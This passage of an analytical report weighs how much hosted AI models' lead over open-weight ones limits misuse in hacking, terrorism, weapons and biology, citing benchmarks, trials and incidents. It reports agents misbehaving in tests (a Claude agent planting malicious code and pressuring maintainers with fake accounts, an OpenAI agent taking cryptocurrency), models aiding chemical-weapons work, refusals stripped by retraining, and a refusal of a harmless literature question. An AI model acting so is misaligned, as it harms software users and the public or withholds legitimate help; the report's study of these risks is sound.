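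Many of the unfixed flaws probably matter little. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program cURL, received 45 reports. By early November he had analysed 34, finding that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirming six as low in severity. The security writer Bruce Schneier complains in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost nobody had patched the dangerous flaws either, and that outsiders cannot check Anthropic's claims because it refuses to publish details.

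Companies that scan their own code do much better at fixing flaws. In three weeks, customers of a Claude scanning tool fixed over 2,100 flaws with Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview. Anthropic says they were fast because they didn't have to go through volunteers. Mozilla fixed more flaws in one version of Firefox than the September ledger lists for 113 open-source projects combined. The lead was worth a good deal to organisations that had the model, owned the code and employed people to repair it, but much less to everyone who depends on software maintained by a few volunteers.

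Delay also carries a risk, because an attacker with a good model could find the flaws still waiting in Anthropic's queue. By September the ledger included 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so somebody else had evidently found these first.

### How a published fix helps attackers

Once a fix is public, attackers can use it to find the flaw and attack computers that haven't been updated. The time between a fix becoming public and reaching users is called the patch gap. Attackers have always been able to use this gap, but turning a fix into a working exploit used to take scarce expertise and often a lot of time.

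Hosted models were the first to remove much of that obstacle. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. It also built 8 complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, so keeping code secret gives less protection than it used to.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI then used GLM-5.3 to produce exploits for all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The researchers tried to imitate an unsophisticated attacker who knew only what was public when each version came out. The model had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest success took 12 hours. Visiting a prepared web page would have been enough to expose files on a user's computer. No company hosting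 the model refused or blocked the work, which the researchers had described as a security exercise.

The $1,000 per version excludes the cost of earlier work. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work in total, including a realistic test environment and preliminary trials. It spent about as much on Google's Chrome without success, but Ament and colleagues do not consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe. The attacks on the newest Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. Epoch reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in the 27 October version, and this should make similar attacks harder.

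Mozilla had used its early access about as well as anyone, and a free model still broke six consecutive versions of its browser. Months of preparation had removed many old flaws, but each new fix opened a short period in which attackers could use it to build an exploit. Browser makers can hide fixes until the update is ready and release updates faster. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, which limits how long such an exploit stays useful, though the two days of work needed to build one still fit easily within a week.

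Glasswing's successes make this problem worse for anyone slow to update, because more repairs give attackers more clues. Microsoft's monthly update fixed 622 flaws in July, not counting another 427 in the code that its Edge browser shares with Chrome (Ullrich, *Microsoft Patch Tuesday July 2026*, 2026). The September update fixed 973 (Baran, *Massive Microsoft Patch Tuesday September 2026*, 2026). Attackers were already using two of the flaws fixed each month. The September update came out eleven days after GLM-5.3's weights, so the flaws it fixed were still open on Windows computers when attackers got the model.

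### Black October

Some security experts called October 2026 "Black October" because so many serious flaws and break-ins became public that month. *AISN #84* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes growing fears of a "hackpocalypse" in which AI-assisted hackers knock out large parts of the internet.

The most important disclosure was php2shell, a pair of flaws about ten years old in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Researchers found them with the help of AI models. On 21 October the American cyber defence agency CISA said it had not seen anyone exploit them. Five days later it listed them as under attack and gave civilian federal agencies until 29 October to fix their systems, according to *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* (Lake, 2026). Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake that AI was making old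 flaws easier to find and exploit, but that defence had not sped up.

Reports of attacks also rose. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, 2026). On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, 2026).

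These figures are hard to connect to open models. Many of the Japanese breaches are thought to involve AI, but a count of reports doesn't show which software the intruders used. One attack on a shared supplier can also produce reports from many of its customers. The timing fits GLM-5.3, which had been public for about five weeks when October began. But it fits equally well with the other causes that Britain's NCSC named in November, because attack software built for security testers and resold access to hosted models were also spreading then.

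Criminals clearly used AI in some cases. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes attacks on an estimated 62 organisations, with people approving the agents' steps. In another case, a hacker used ARTEX, an agent made for testing defences. Such software can run on different models, so we can't tell from the tool's name whether the attacker needed an open model.

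Other October stories didn't involve anyone switching to an open model. Several were about what hosted models did during their developers' or testers' own work. In a test by AISI in July, a Claude Mythos 5 agent tried to slip malicious code into an unrelated software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainers to accept it, but they refused. An OpenAI research agent took cryptocurrency of little real value from a wallet it didn't own. Lake attributes some of the month's incidents to human error. A major incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance added to the alarm, but Lambert points out that the cryptocurrency industry has a long history of hacks.

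Unlike the attacks, the disclosures show defenders preparing as they should, even if the headlines are frightening. Researchers find a ten-year-old flaw, for example, and publish a fix. Hosted models probably caused much of the rise in such discoveries and contributed to the patch gaps that followed. Open models probably contributed to the rise in attacks, but nobody yet knows how much.

### Did the lead soften the blow?

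Lambert collects several severe warnings from April. The podcaster Rob Wiblin warned that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster", and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warned that it would bring "chaos". By early December there had been many more intrusions than usual, but nobody had traced a breakdown of public infrastructure to an open model.

Anthropic's explanation would be that defenders had a head start, so by the time attackers downloaded GLM-5.3, the makers of browsers, operating systems and cloud services had already repaired many of the best targets. The other explanation is that the danger was always manageable, because an exploit is only one part of an attack and most flaws are of little use to criminals. Lambert, who is close to this view, says the strain on emergency security teams in October looks like the system working.

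Of 300 published flaws credited to Anthropic or Glasswing, attackers had exploited only two by late September, according to an analysis by Garrity that The Hacker News cites. Perhaps defenders repaired the other 298 before anyone could use them, or perhaps hardly anyone would have attacked them anyway. It is hard to tell which from this count, which also stops about a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out and leaves out flaws that are still secret.

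Doubts about how exceptional Mythos was support the second reading. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such a model, and that the security company Aisle claimed to outperform Mythos in several tests. If so, attackers could have found those bugs too, and restricting Mythos withheld less than it seemed to. This argument is stronger for finding bugs than for building exploits, because Mythos Preview did much better than its contemporaries in independent tests of exploit building.

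The php2shell flaws were still in software that runs most of the web after more than six months of Glasswing, so the lead had not come close to eliminating the worst flaws. But researchers published them before CISA had seen any attack, which gave website owners a few days they would not have had if criminals had found the flaws first.

A better test would compare software whose makers had access to Mythos Preview with similar software whose makers didn't, and count how often attackers broke into each after August. Without that test, the lead seems most likely to have reduced the harm to large companies' products and done little for most open-source projects. GLM-5.3's limits in long attacks probably helped everyone, but that protection will last only until an open model catches up in long attacks too.

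### Systems that are rarely patched

A lead is worth less when updates arrive slowly. A simple calculation shows how much less. Let L be the length of the lead, d the time needed to find a flaw and release a fix, and h the time in which half of the computers still without the fix install it. The share still exposed when the lead ends is then:

share exposed = (1/2)^((L − d)/h)

Suppose the lead is five months and finding and fixing the flaw takes three, which leaves two months to install the fix. These numbers and the values of h in the table are invented.

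| Half of the remaining computers install the fix every | Share exposed when the lead ends |
|---|---|
| Week | Under 1% |
| 3 months | 63% |
| 12 months | 89% |

If the fix takes longer than the lead, every computer is still exposed when the lead ends. Doubling the lead to ten months would lower the figure for the slowest group only to 67%. For such systems, installing fixes faster would help more than a few extra months of refusals.

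Slow patching is common. The rating agency Moody's found that flaws under attack typically take three months to patch, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Ransomware gangs had been exploiting a flaw in SonicWall firewalls, which companies use to protect their networks, since at least September 2024. That December, at least 48,933 of the devices were still unpatched and reachable from the internet, and attacks surged again in the summer of 2025, according to the security training institute SANS. Because the old flaw still worked, these gangs did not need an AI model to find a new one.

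Organisations that cannot update quickly can still use a lead to take other precautions. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, logins that need more than a password, and detailed logs. These protect against undiscovered flaws as well as those with a fix, and they don't require access to a restricted model.

### Harms that have no patch

One software patch can protect millions of people, but most of the other harms that open models make easier have no equivalent fix. A developer can't issue an update that stops a photograph from being turned into a fake nude or makes a lonely person immune to a romance scam. If a hosted image model had been six months ahead of open ones, its refusals would have delayed some of the fake nudes. Once open models caught up, the victims would have been as exposed as before, unless lawmakers and platforms had used the six months to act.

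The delay itself still has value because it spares people who would have been harmed in the meantime. It also gives governments time to pass laws and companies time to build detection, although these take longer than a software fix and work less completely. Defences against biological weapons have the same limits, and Amodei is concerned that one could take years. AISI cautions that its estimate of the lag covers only hacking, not other abilities.

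## Attack planning, explosives and chemical weapons

Bombings and shootings can't be prevented with a software patch either, so a refusal can help only before the attack. For most of these attacks, an AI model adds little to what a search engine finds. Instructions for simple explosives have been in print for decades, and an attacker's harder problems are getting the materials, handling them without an accident and keeping the plan secret. Open-weight models are very probably full substitutes for hosted ones, because this kind of planning needs no rare ability. Chemical agents may be an exception. Making them takes laboratory skill that an expert adviser could partly replace, and the best hosted models may be better advisers than the best open ones, though there is little public evidence on this.

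### How often 27 models helped

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) announced the first benchmark specifically for terrorist misuse of AI. The London non-profit had listed about 150 kinds of misuse and had tested 26 of them on 27 models when it published the results in July 2026. Of these models, 23 were open-weight and four were closed. Two of the open-weight models were copies that third parties had modified to remove refusals, and the testers compared them with the standard versions.

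The testers wrote three versions of each request, in which the user openly wanted to cause harm, gave no purpose, or claimed to be a researcher. Each model had one attempt at each request, and the testers asked no follow-up questions and used no tricks to defeat refusals. The testers graded almost 2,500 responses, or about 90 per model.

| Result | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Full refusal | 57% |
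| Refusal at the start, then the full answer anyway | 15% |
| Usable help beyond what a web search easily finds | About a third |
| Compliance when the user stated a harmful purpose | 17% |
| Compliance when the user claimed to be a researcher | 42% |
| Compliance by the two models without refusals | 89% and 100% |

DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) summarised the study as finding that about a third of chatbots might help extremists. But the figure is a share of responses, some of which may have come from models that usually refuse.

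Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with China's MiniMax close behind. The two modified copies and two models from the French company Mistral ranked lowest. Tech Against Terrorism concluded that openness did not separate the safer models from the less safe ones. The test included only four closed models, so it could hardly have detected a modest difference between open and closed models. The conclusion also holds only for models as published, since users can remove Falcon3's refusals but not Claude's.

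Refusals also depended heavily on the subject. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons and obtaining firearms. They complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about avoiding detection and about planning by AI agents. Developers seem to have trained their models on the requests that were easiest to anticipate, such as those about explosives.

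### What a compliant answer is worth

Compliance measures only a model's willingness to answer, and a compliant answer can be wrong or repeat what is in an encyclopedia. In this test, 43% of responses were not full refusals, but only about a third of all responses gave usable help, so roughly one in ten engaged with the request without being much use. Some answers from the two models that complied with nearly everything may also have been of little use, because removing refusals can damage a model's abilities.

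To estimate uplift, the testers ran automated web searches that imitated what a competent person could find in a similar time, then graded how much the models' answers added to the results. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond the search results. Nine gave at least one answer that was technically accurate and detailed enough to act on. These counts don't measure how often models gave such answers, because a single one was enough for a model to be included.

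The comparison is better than most in this field, but nobody tried to carry out the instructions, so it can't show whether the text would have got a reader any further. A quick automated search may also miss what a determined person would find in a few weeks on extremist forums. On the other hand, single answers leave out the help that someone gets by returning to a chatbot every day. Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, concedes that a determined person will eventually find most of the information, but told DW that "a bomb-making coach" is very different from a bomb-making manual.

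Rueben Dass, who studies terrorism at a Singapore research institute, expects more attacks to involve AI but doubts that AI will make them more successful. Dass is probably right about attacks with knives, guns and vehicles, which need little technical advice. Hadley's point is stronger for explosives, where a beginner makes mistakes and could ask a model about each one. But open-weight models have for some time been good at helping people fix mistakes in ordinary procedures, so hosted models have little advantage there.

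Hosted models also help more often than their developers intend. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, November 2026) reported that federal investigators posing as ordinary users got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan a bombing and an attack on the electrical grid. The Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN had earlier asked ten chatbots questions about planning violence. Perplexity assisted in all of its responses and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude discouraged violence 76% of the time, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Someone refused by one hosted chatbot could therefore have tried another without downloading a model.

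### Which chatbots attackers used

In the documented cases, attackers mostly used ordinary hosted chatbots, especially ChatGPT. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said at the time that the answers contained warnings and information already public on the internet. A 16-year-old who stabbed classmates in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025 had written a manifesto with ChatGPT's help.

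The help in other cases also required little capability. Massachusetts prosecutors say that a teenager charged with murdering his mother and brother had asked ChatGPT for "theoretical ideas or fantasy stories" about killing his family (Tsui and Riess, 2026, *Teen charged with murder of mother and brother used ChatGPT*). A plea of not guilty was entered in August 2026. Any small open-weight model could have written such stories. If they mattered, it was probably because they encouraged someone already considering violence, which a search engine does not do in the same way.

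*Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), an analysis by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, identifies at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. Tech Against Terrorism, which also includes other mass violence, counts more than 30 public cases worldwide, with more than 70 deaths linked to them. The attackers in these cases used AI, but AI did not necessarily cause the deaths. Emily Klein, who researches online extremism, told DW that there isn't necessarily evidence of AI creating more terrorists, but that it can validate someone's grievance and so speed them towards violence.

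The fullest account of how a group uses AI comes from Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University, who conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that they described using AI for weapons support, tactical planning, secrecy and reviews of past missions. ADF Magazine, which covers African security, lists ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek among the tools. Fighters in the field most likely used DeepSeek's app rather than running its weights themselves, since the full model needs a server.

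One former fighter valued AI because "trial and error can kill you", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). But fighters still died when one faction used AI to copy a motorcycle stunt from a film so that they could jump over trenches. Eighteen died in training and eight made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. These accounts rely on the memories of former members, who may exaggerate, though the motorcycle story does not flatter them.

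These attackers had little reason to switch to open-weight models, because hosted ones gave them what they asked for. Klein and a colleague found some extremists on messaging channels sharing the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. This apparent reliance on hosted models is also more likely to be real than it is in cybercrime, where private use often goes unseen. Police usually seize an attacker's phone and computer, and would easily find a model stored there.

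If attackers stay with hosted services, the developer may be able to warn someone. British Columbia announced that it would sue OpenAI for failing to report violent ChatGPT activity by an 18-year-old who carried out a school shooting there in February 2026, according to DW. If the shooter had used a private open-weight model, the developer would have had no activity to report. For lone attackers, who are often teenagers acting on a grievance, the chance of being noticed probably matters more than the information a refusal withholds.

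### Weapons engineers who used Claude

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic published its most detailed account of how people misuse Claude, as The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reported. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes six cases of work on conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. These users already had hardware and expertise, and most of them used Claude for programming or clerical work.

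The Yemeni group was developing a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and another family of missiles. It used Claude Code in place of software engineers to write programs that steer and stabilise a vehicle in flight. One copy of Claude wrote code, another did research and a third checked the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic found no evidence that the group had fielded a working weapon.

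Three other cases also involved weapons software:

- A small team of Russian freelancers wrote control software for a swarm of exploding drones. The design let the drones choose targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. The team tested it in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards.
- A user in China drafted a specification and a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to stop torpedoes, and had Claude criticise each draft in the role of a hostile reviewer.
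- Another user in China built about 16 software modules for jamming radar and suppressing air defences, then changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan.

In the last two cases, one user sought goods for Russian customers in ways that evaded European trade controls, and another gathered public information on microwave weapons and their suppliers. Each request for a price quote or supplier list looked harmless on its own. As with the Cambodian scammers, the purpose was clear only from the account as a whole.

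Claude helped in these cases mostly with programming, research and paperwork, and open-weight models have nearly caught up in all three. The users worked with Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which are not Anthropic's strongest, and GLM-5.3 comes close even to Claude Fable 5 on software engineering tests. An organisation that can build rockets can also afford the hardware to run these models, so for such groups H_o is close to H_c, and s is probably high.

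Two of the groups already had alternatives to Claude. The Yemenis had built an offline simulation toolkit that did not depend on it, and the Chinese user who worked on air defences ran a private model alongside Claude. The bans will have slowed and inconvenienced them but probably did not end their programmes.

Governments and journalists normally piece together secret weapons work from wreckage and public records. Anthropic could observe some of it directly, and it passed information on to public and private partners. Anthropic has since added classifiers to block work on weapons and powerful explosives. These may push users towards private models, which would leave Anthropic able to see less of this work.

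### Why chemical agents may be different

Someone who has a recipe for a chemical agent still has to obtain restricted ingredients, make the substance without being poisoned and release it effectively. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists, money and its own production site when it attacked the Tokyo underground with the nerve agent sarin in 1995. Few would-be attackers have any of these. An AI model can't supply ingredients or a laboratory, but it might provide some of the missing expertise. An article for GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, argues that models narrow the gap between wanting to cause mass harm and knowing how when they diagnose problems and guide a beginner through them.

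The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* contains the best public measurements of the underlying skill. The institute asked models more than 280 open-ended chemistry questions on designing experiments, laboratory techniques and general knowledge. Human experts, most with doctorates, scored 48% on these questions and 38% on the questions about troubleshooting experiments. Models now outscore the experts on both, although they reached that point later in chemistry than in biology. The best models beat the experts at troubleshooting by almost 90%, but this figure appears to come from biology, because the institute gives it next to the biologists' baseline.

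These tests cover legitimate chemistry, and the institute keeps the details of its most sensitive tasks secret. The tests also rely on written answers, but a chemist who scores 38% on them may notice a smell, a colour or a leaking seal that a beginner would not think to mention to a chatbot. A model's beating experts on such questions is therefore good evidence of its knowledge, but only weak evidence that a novice could use it to make a dangerous substance.

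The models in the study came out no later than October 2025, and the institute estimated that open models trail closed ones by four to eight months. If chemistry follows the general pattern, open-weight models had caught up with those hosted models by about June 2026. Any advantage hosted models have in late 2026 would then come from later improvements. That advantage might be large for a long project with many failures, where small differences in judgement add up, but close to zero if both kinds of model already provide enough information and the remaining obstacles are ingredients and equipment.

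Evidence on refusals is no firmer. The low refusal rate for improvised chemical weapons in the terrorism benchmark is worrying, but it is a poor guide to refusals for military nerve agents. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had knowingly supported efforts towards chemical weapons "in small ways" in some tests where they operated a computer, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). This shows a gap in the models' refusals but not how useful the help would have been. The UK AI Security Institute found that safeguards were strongest against biological misuse and often much easier to defeat in other areas, so chemical requests probably face weaker safeguards than biological ones.

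Real cases offer little guidance either. Some of Juelich's interviewees said that Boko Haram had once considered weapons of mass casualty, but its use of AI remained conventional. The seven kinds of misuse in Anthropic's September report do not include chemical weapons, though one of its biological cases concerned toxins. Anthropic publishes only selected cases, so this omission is weak evidence that nobody tried.

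Refusals therefore prevent little harm from simple explosives, where H_c is small, unless they deter someone who would have used the chatbot as a coach. For chemical agents, H_c may be much larger, and even a modest advantage for closed models would justify strict refusals because one successful attack could kill many people. A trial could measure that advantage safely by having beginners attempt a harmless synthesis of similar difficulty using the best hosted model, the best open model or a search engine. Researchers have already run similar trials in biology.

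## Expert help with biological protocols

Researchers have tested how much AI helps people with biology tasks, but chemistry still lacks trials of this kind. In one biology trial, beginners with AI models solved written problems about four times as accurately as beginners with only the internet. In another, where people did the work by hand in a laboratory, AI made little measurable difference.

Biology is still the area where refusals by hosted models are most likely to matter. Some pathogens spread from person to person, so one successful attack could kill far more people than a bomb or a chemical release. Open-weight models have roughly caught up with hosted models on textbook science and seem to be a few months behind on harder biology questions. If hosted models have a large advantage, it is probably in the skills of an experienced laboratory scientist or in long projects, where there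 are the fewest public comparisons.

### Four kinds of help

A protocol is the written procedure for an experiment. There are four ways a model can help someone carry one out, shown here with examples from ordinary, harmless work.

| Kind of help | Example | Likely closed advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Published facts | The temperature at which an enzyme works best | Almost none |
| Tacit knowledge | What healthy cells look like just before they need feeding | Small |
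| Troubleshooting | Why a culture died on the third day | Uncertain |
| Long agentic work | Planning a project, running the software and revising the plan after each result | Probably the largest |

A search engine can find published facts in papers and textbooks. Any large model trained on scientific text can also reproduce most of them, so a refusal to repeat them withholds little.

Tacit knowledge comes from practice, and scientists rarely write it down. A model can learn the parts that someone did record, perhaps in a thesis or an online forum, and can work out the rest from related facts. Troubleshooting uses both recorded and inferred knowledge. The model has to infer why an experiment failed from an incomplete description, and a wrong guess can waste weeks of the user's time.

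In hacking, hosted models have their largest lead over open-weight models in long tasks that an agent carries out alone. The same may be true in biology, where a small lead in judgement could matter more than it does in hacking. A hacking agent sees at once when a command fails, but an agent directing laboratory work may wait days to learn that an experiment has failed, so it has fewer chances to correct its mistakes.

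### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had machine learning skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. Training gpt-oss to stop refusing brought refusals close to zero and left its general abilities intact. The researchers then trained it to be as good as possible at biology, with access to a web browser.

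They compared the result with a non-refusing version of o3, a hosted OpenAI model from April 2025, and with three open-weight rivals: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | 1 point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
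| Long written answers on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting experiments | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
| Average of four outside tests | About equal | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |

On the long written answers, the ordinary version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused the questions, while the retrained version beat the human experts. A low score from a model that refuses is therefore not evidence that it lacks the knowledge. But the retrained model still found fewer mistakes in protocols than experts did, even after extra training aimed at this weakness.

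OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would increase the biological ability of open models slightly at most. The study supports that conclusion for August 2025. If anything, it overstates what gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival models the same extra training and so underestimated what an attacker could get from them.

OpenAI's own study found gpt-oss about level with o3, which still left it behind OpenAI's best hosted product, ChatGPT agent. In July 2025 OpenAI had begun to treat ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology, its term for a model that could give a beginner meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The company rated o3 below that level, and it was restricting ChatGPT agent.

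### How GPT-5.5 compared with experts and other models

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on risks from biotechnology, tested an early version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 using four sets of written questions. OpenAI turned off its biological content filters for the test, but the model could still refuse.

| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5's score |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology, 322 questions, some with images | 52.0% |
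| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Standard laboratory methods | 56.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical work with pathogens of special concern | 64.7% |
| World Class Bio | Knowledge that only a handful of experts have, 96 questions | 53.2% |

GPT-5.5 outscored every human expert on all four tests, except one who had answered only two questions. It also outscored the open-weight models in the comparison. The few models that did better on any of the tests were hosted, and SecureBio had to leave out the questions they refused. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the pathogen test. The questions it answered may well have been the easier ones, so its higher score there means little.

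This ranking shows that hosted models led in the spring of 2026, but not by how much. One of SecureBio's results suggests that a lag of a few months can make very little difference. On World Class Bio, GPT-5.2 scored 56.2% on the questions it answered, slightly more than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released four months later. If hosted models don't improve on rare expert knowledge over four months, an open model that is four months behind may perform just as well.

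SecureBio also tested GPT-5.5 as an agent on tasks that combined biology with programming, including writing instructions for a laboratory robot. GPT-5.5 beat the median human expert but set no records, and it sometimes lost points through trivial programming errors. Open-weight models write code nearly as well as hosted ones, so hosted models probably have no lasting advantage in this part of the work.

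### Tests that no longer show a gap

Some science tests are now so easy that they no longer distinguish the best open models from the best hosted ones. The percentages below come from CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and FrontierScience contains olympiad problems in the same subjects. PortBench is a programming test in which a model rewrites whole programs in another language, which takes much longer than answering a question.

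| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| FrontierScience | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| PortBench | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

On GPQA, the open-weight GLM-5.2 is level with Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.5 points behind Mythos Preview, well within the margin of error. On PortBench, a programming test, it gets about half of Mythos Preview's score. A model that scores 91% on a test can't trail another by more than nine points, however much better the other one is. The tie on GPQA is therefore no evidence against a gap in biology as wide as the one in programming, though the table doesn't prove that such a gap exists.

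Comparisons with human experts have the same problem. Earlier OpenAI models had already beaten all the experts on three of SecureBio's four tests, so ranking newer models against those experts can't distinguish them on those tests. The raw scores are more useful because GPT-5.5 still got between a third and a half of the questions wrong, which leaves room for a better model to score higher.

OpenAI has started to use harder tests. In one, described by Turner (2026) in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. The test uses 21 results that seven academics have not yet published, so the model can't have memorised the answers, but 21 is too few to separate models of similar ability. In another, by the company Sequitur Research, GPT-6.2 Astra had to carry out as much as it could of a simulated laboratory project on harmless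 organisms. This test comes closest to measuring long agentic work. Running the best open-weight models through the same simulation would show more about how far closed models are ahead than more exam questions would.

### What is known about the open models of 2026

SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on biology and hacking and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both, according to The Next Web. CAISI found a similar gap in general ability, estimating that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about level with GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Neither result shows how much that lag matters to someone working on a dangerous protocol.

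There is less evidence about newer models, partly because testers have concentrated on hacking, as UK AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3. GLM-5.3's jump in cyber performance in August is a poor guide to its ability in biology, since Z.ai had trained it on cyber tasks.

A small comparison by working scientists suggests that open models are already good at some of this work. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes how two researchers asked several models to explain a standard way of preparing patient samples for genetic analysis, using published papers. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. One of the researchers, an expert on the method, scored the explanations from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro at 85% each and the one from Claude Opus 5 at 75%. DeepSeek's explanation took three and a half minutes and cost five cents.

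The comparison covers one question and one grader. The two top answers came from models on their maximum effort setting, while Opus 5 ran on "high". On that same setting, Kimi K3 also got 75%. The task was to find and summarise published research, where closed models are least likely to have an advantage, so the result doesn't show that Kimi K3 can rescue a failing experiment as well as Opus 5 can. But for reading the literature, the help that Opus 5.5 refused to give was available elsewhere for a few cents.

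### Better answers, but little change at the bench

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), researchers from the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and other organisations compared beginners who could use AI models with beginners who had only the internet. The participants worked through eight sets of written problems relevant to biosecurity, all on a computer ("in silico").

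The beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Human experts had taken four of the eight sets, and the beginners with AI beat them on three of those. The models often did better alone than when beginners used them, so the beginners weren't getting all the help the models could give. They may have asked the wrong questions or overruled a correct answer.

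*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Hong and colleagues, reports a laboratory trial that randomly assigned 153 beginners to work with AI models or with the internet alone. The participants attempted a series of tasks that together resemble a workflow in viral genetics. Very few people in either group completed the core of that workflow.

Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made people 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but the interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are compatible with AI lowering success by about a quarter, having no effect, or more than doubling it. People with AI tended to get further through the steps, and the difference was clearest in growing cells. A much smaller trial, in which ten beginners tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, also suggested that AI helped but was just as inconclusive.

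Beginners in these trials didn't know how to handle the equipment, and wrong answers from the models sometimes delayed them. A fourfold gain on written tasks can shrink to almost nothing in the lab if most failures come from poor manual skill. For this group, using the models of mid-2025, H_c was probably small. H_o can't have been much smaller, so refusals could have prevented little harm.

Hong and colleagues ran the trial before GPT-5.5 existed, and later models may be better at noticing that a beginner has misunderstood something. Repeating the trial for each new model is impractical, because a study large enough to give a clear result costs millions and is out of date when the next model appears. Jasper Götting of SecureBio has suggested an alternative, which Stephen Turner quotes in his newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*. Researchers would record where a model helped or misled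 people during a trial, then look for benchmark questions on which models succeed or fail in the same places. Anyone could then run those questions on a new model for a fraction of the cost of a trial.

Götting's method would also make it easy to include open-weight models. None of the trials above compared an open-weight model with a hosted one, so they measure how much AI helps beyond the internet, but not how much more hosted models help than open-weight ones.

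### What trained scientists might gain

A trained biologist has the manual skills that the beginners lacked and is better able to notice when a model is wrong. Zhang lists prior knowledge of the field as one of six attacker attributes that testers should specify in advance, because the same model can be useless to one person and valuable to another. Beginners far outnumber experienced people, but a few experienced people may account for most of the danger.

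No published trial seems to have tested whether AI helps trained scientists do dangerous kinds of work in a real laboratory. The existing trials with experts have tested only written plans. In 2024 OpenAI ran a trial with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave some of each group access to GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with it scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant.

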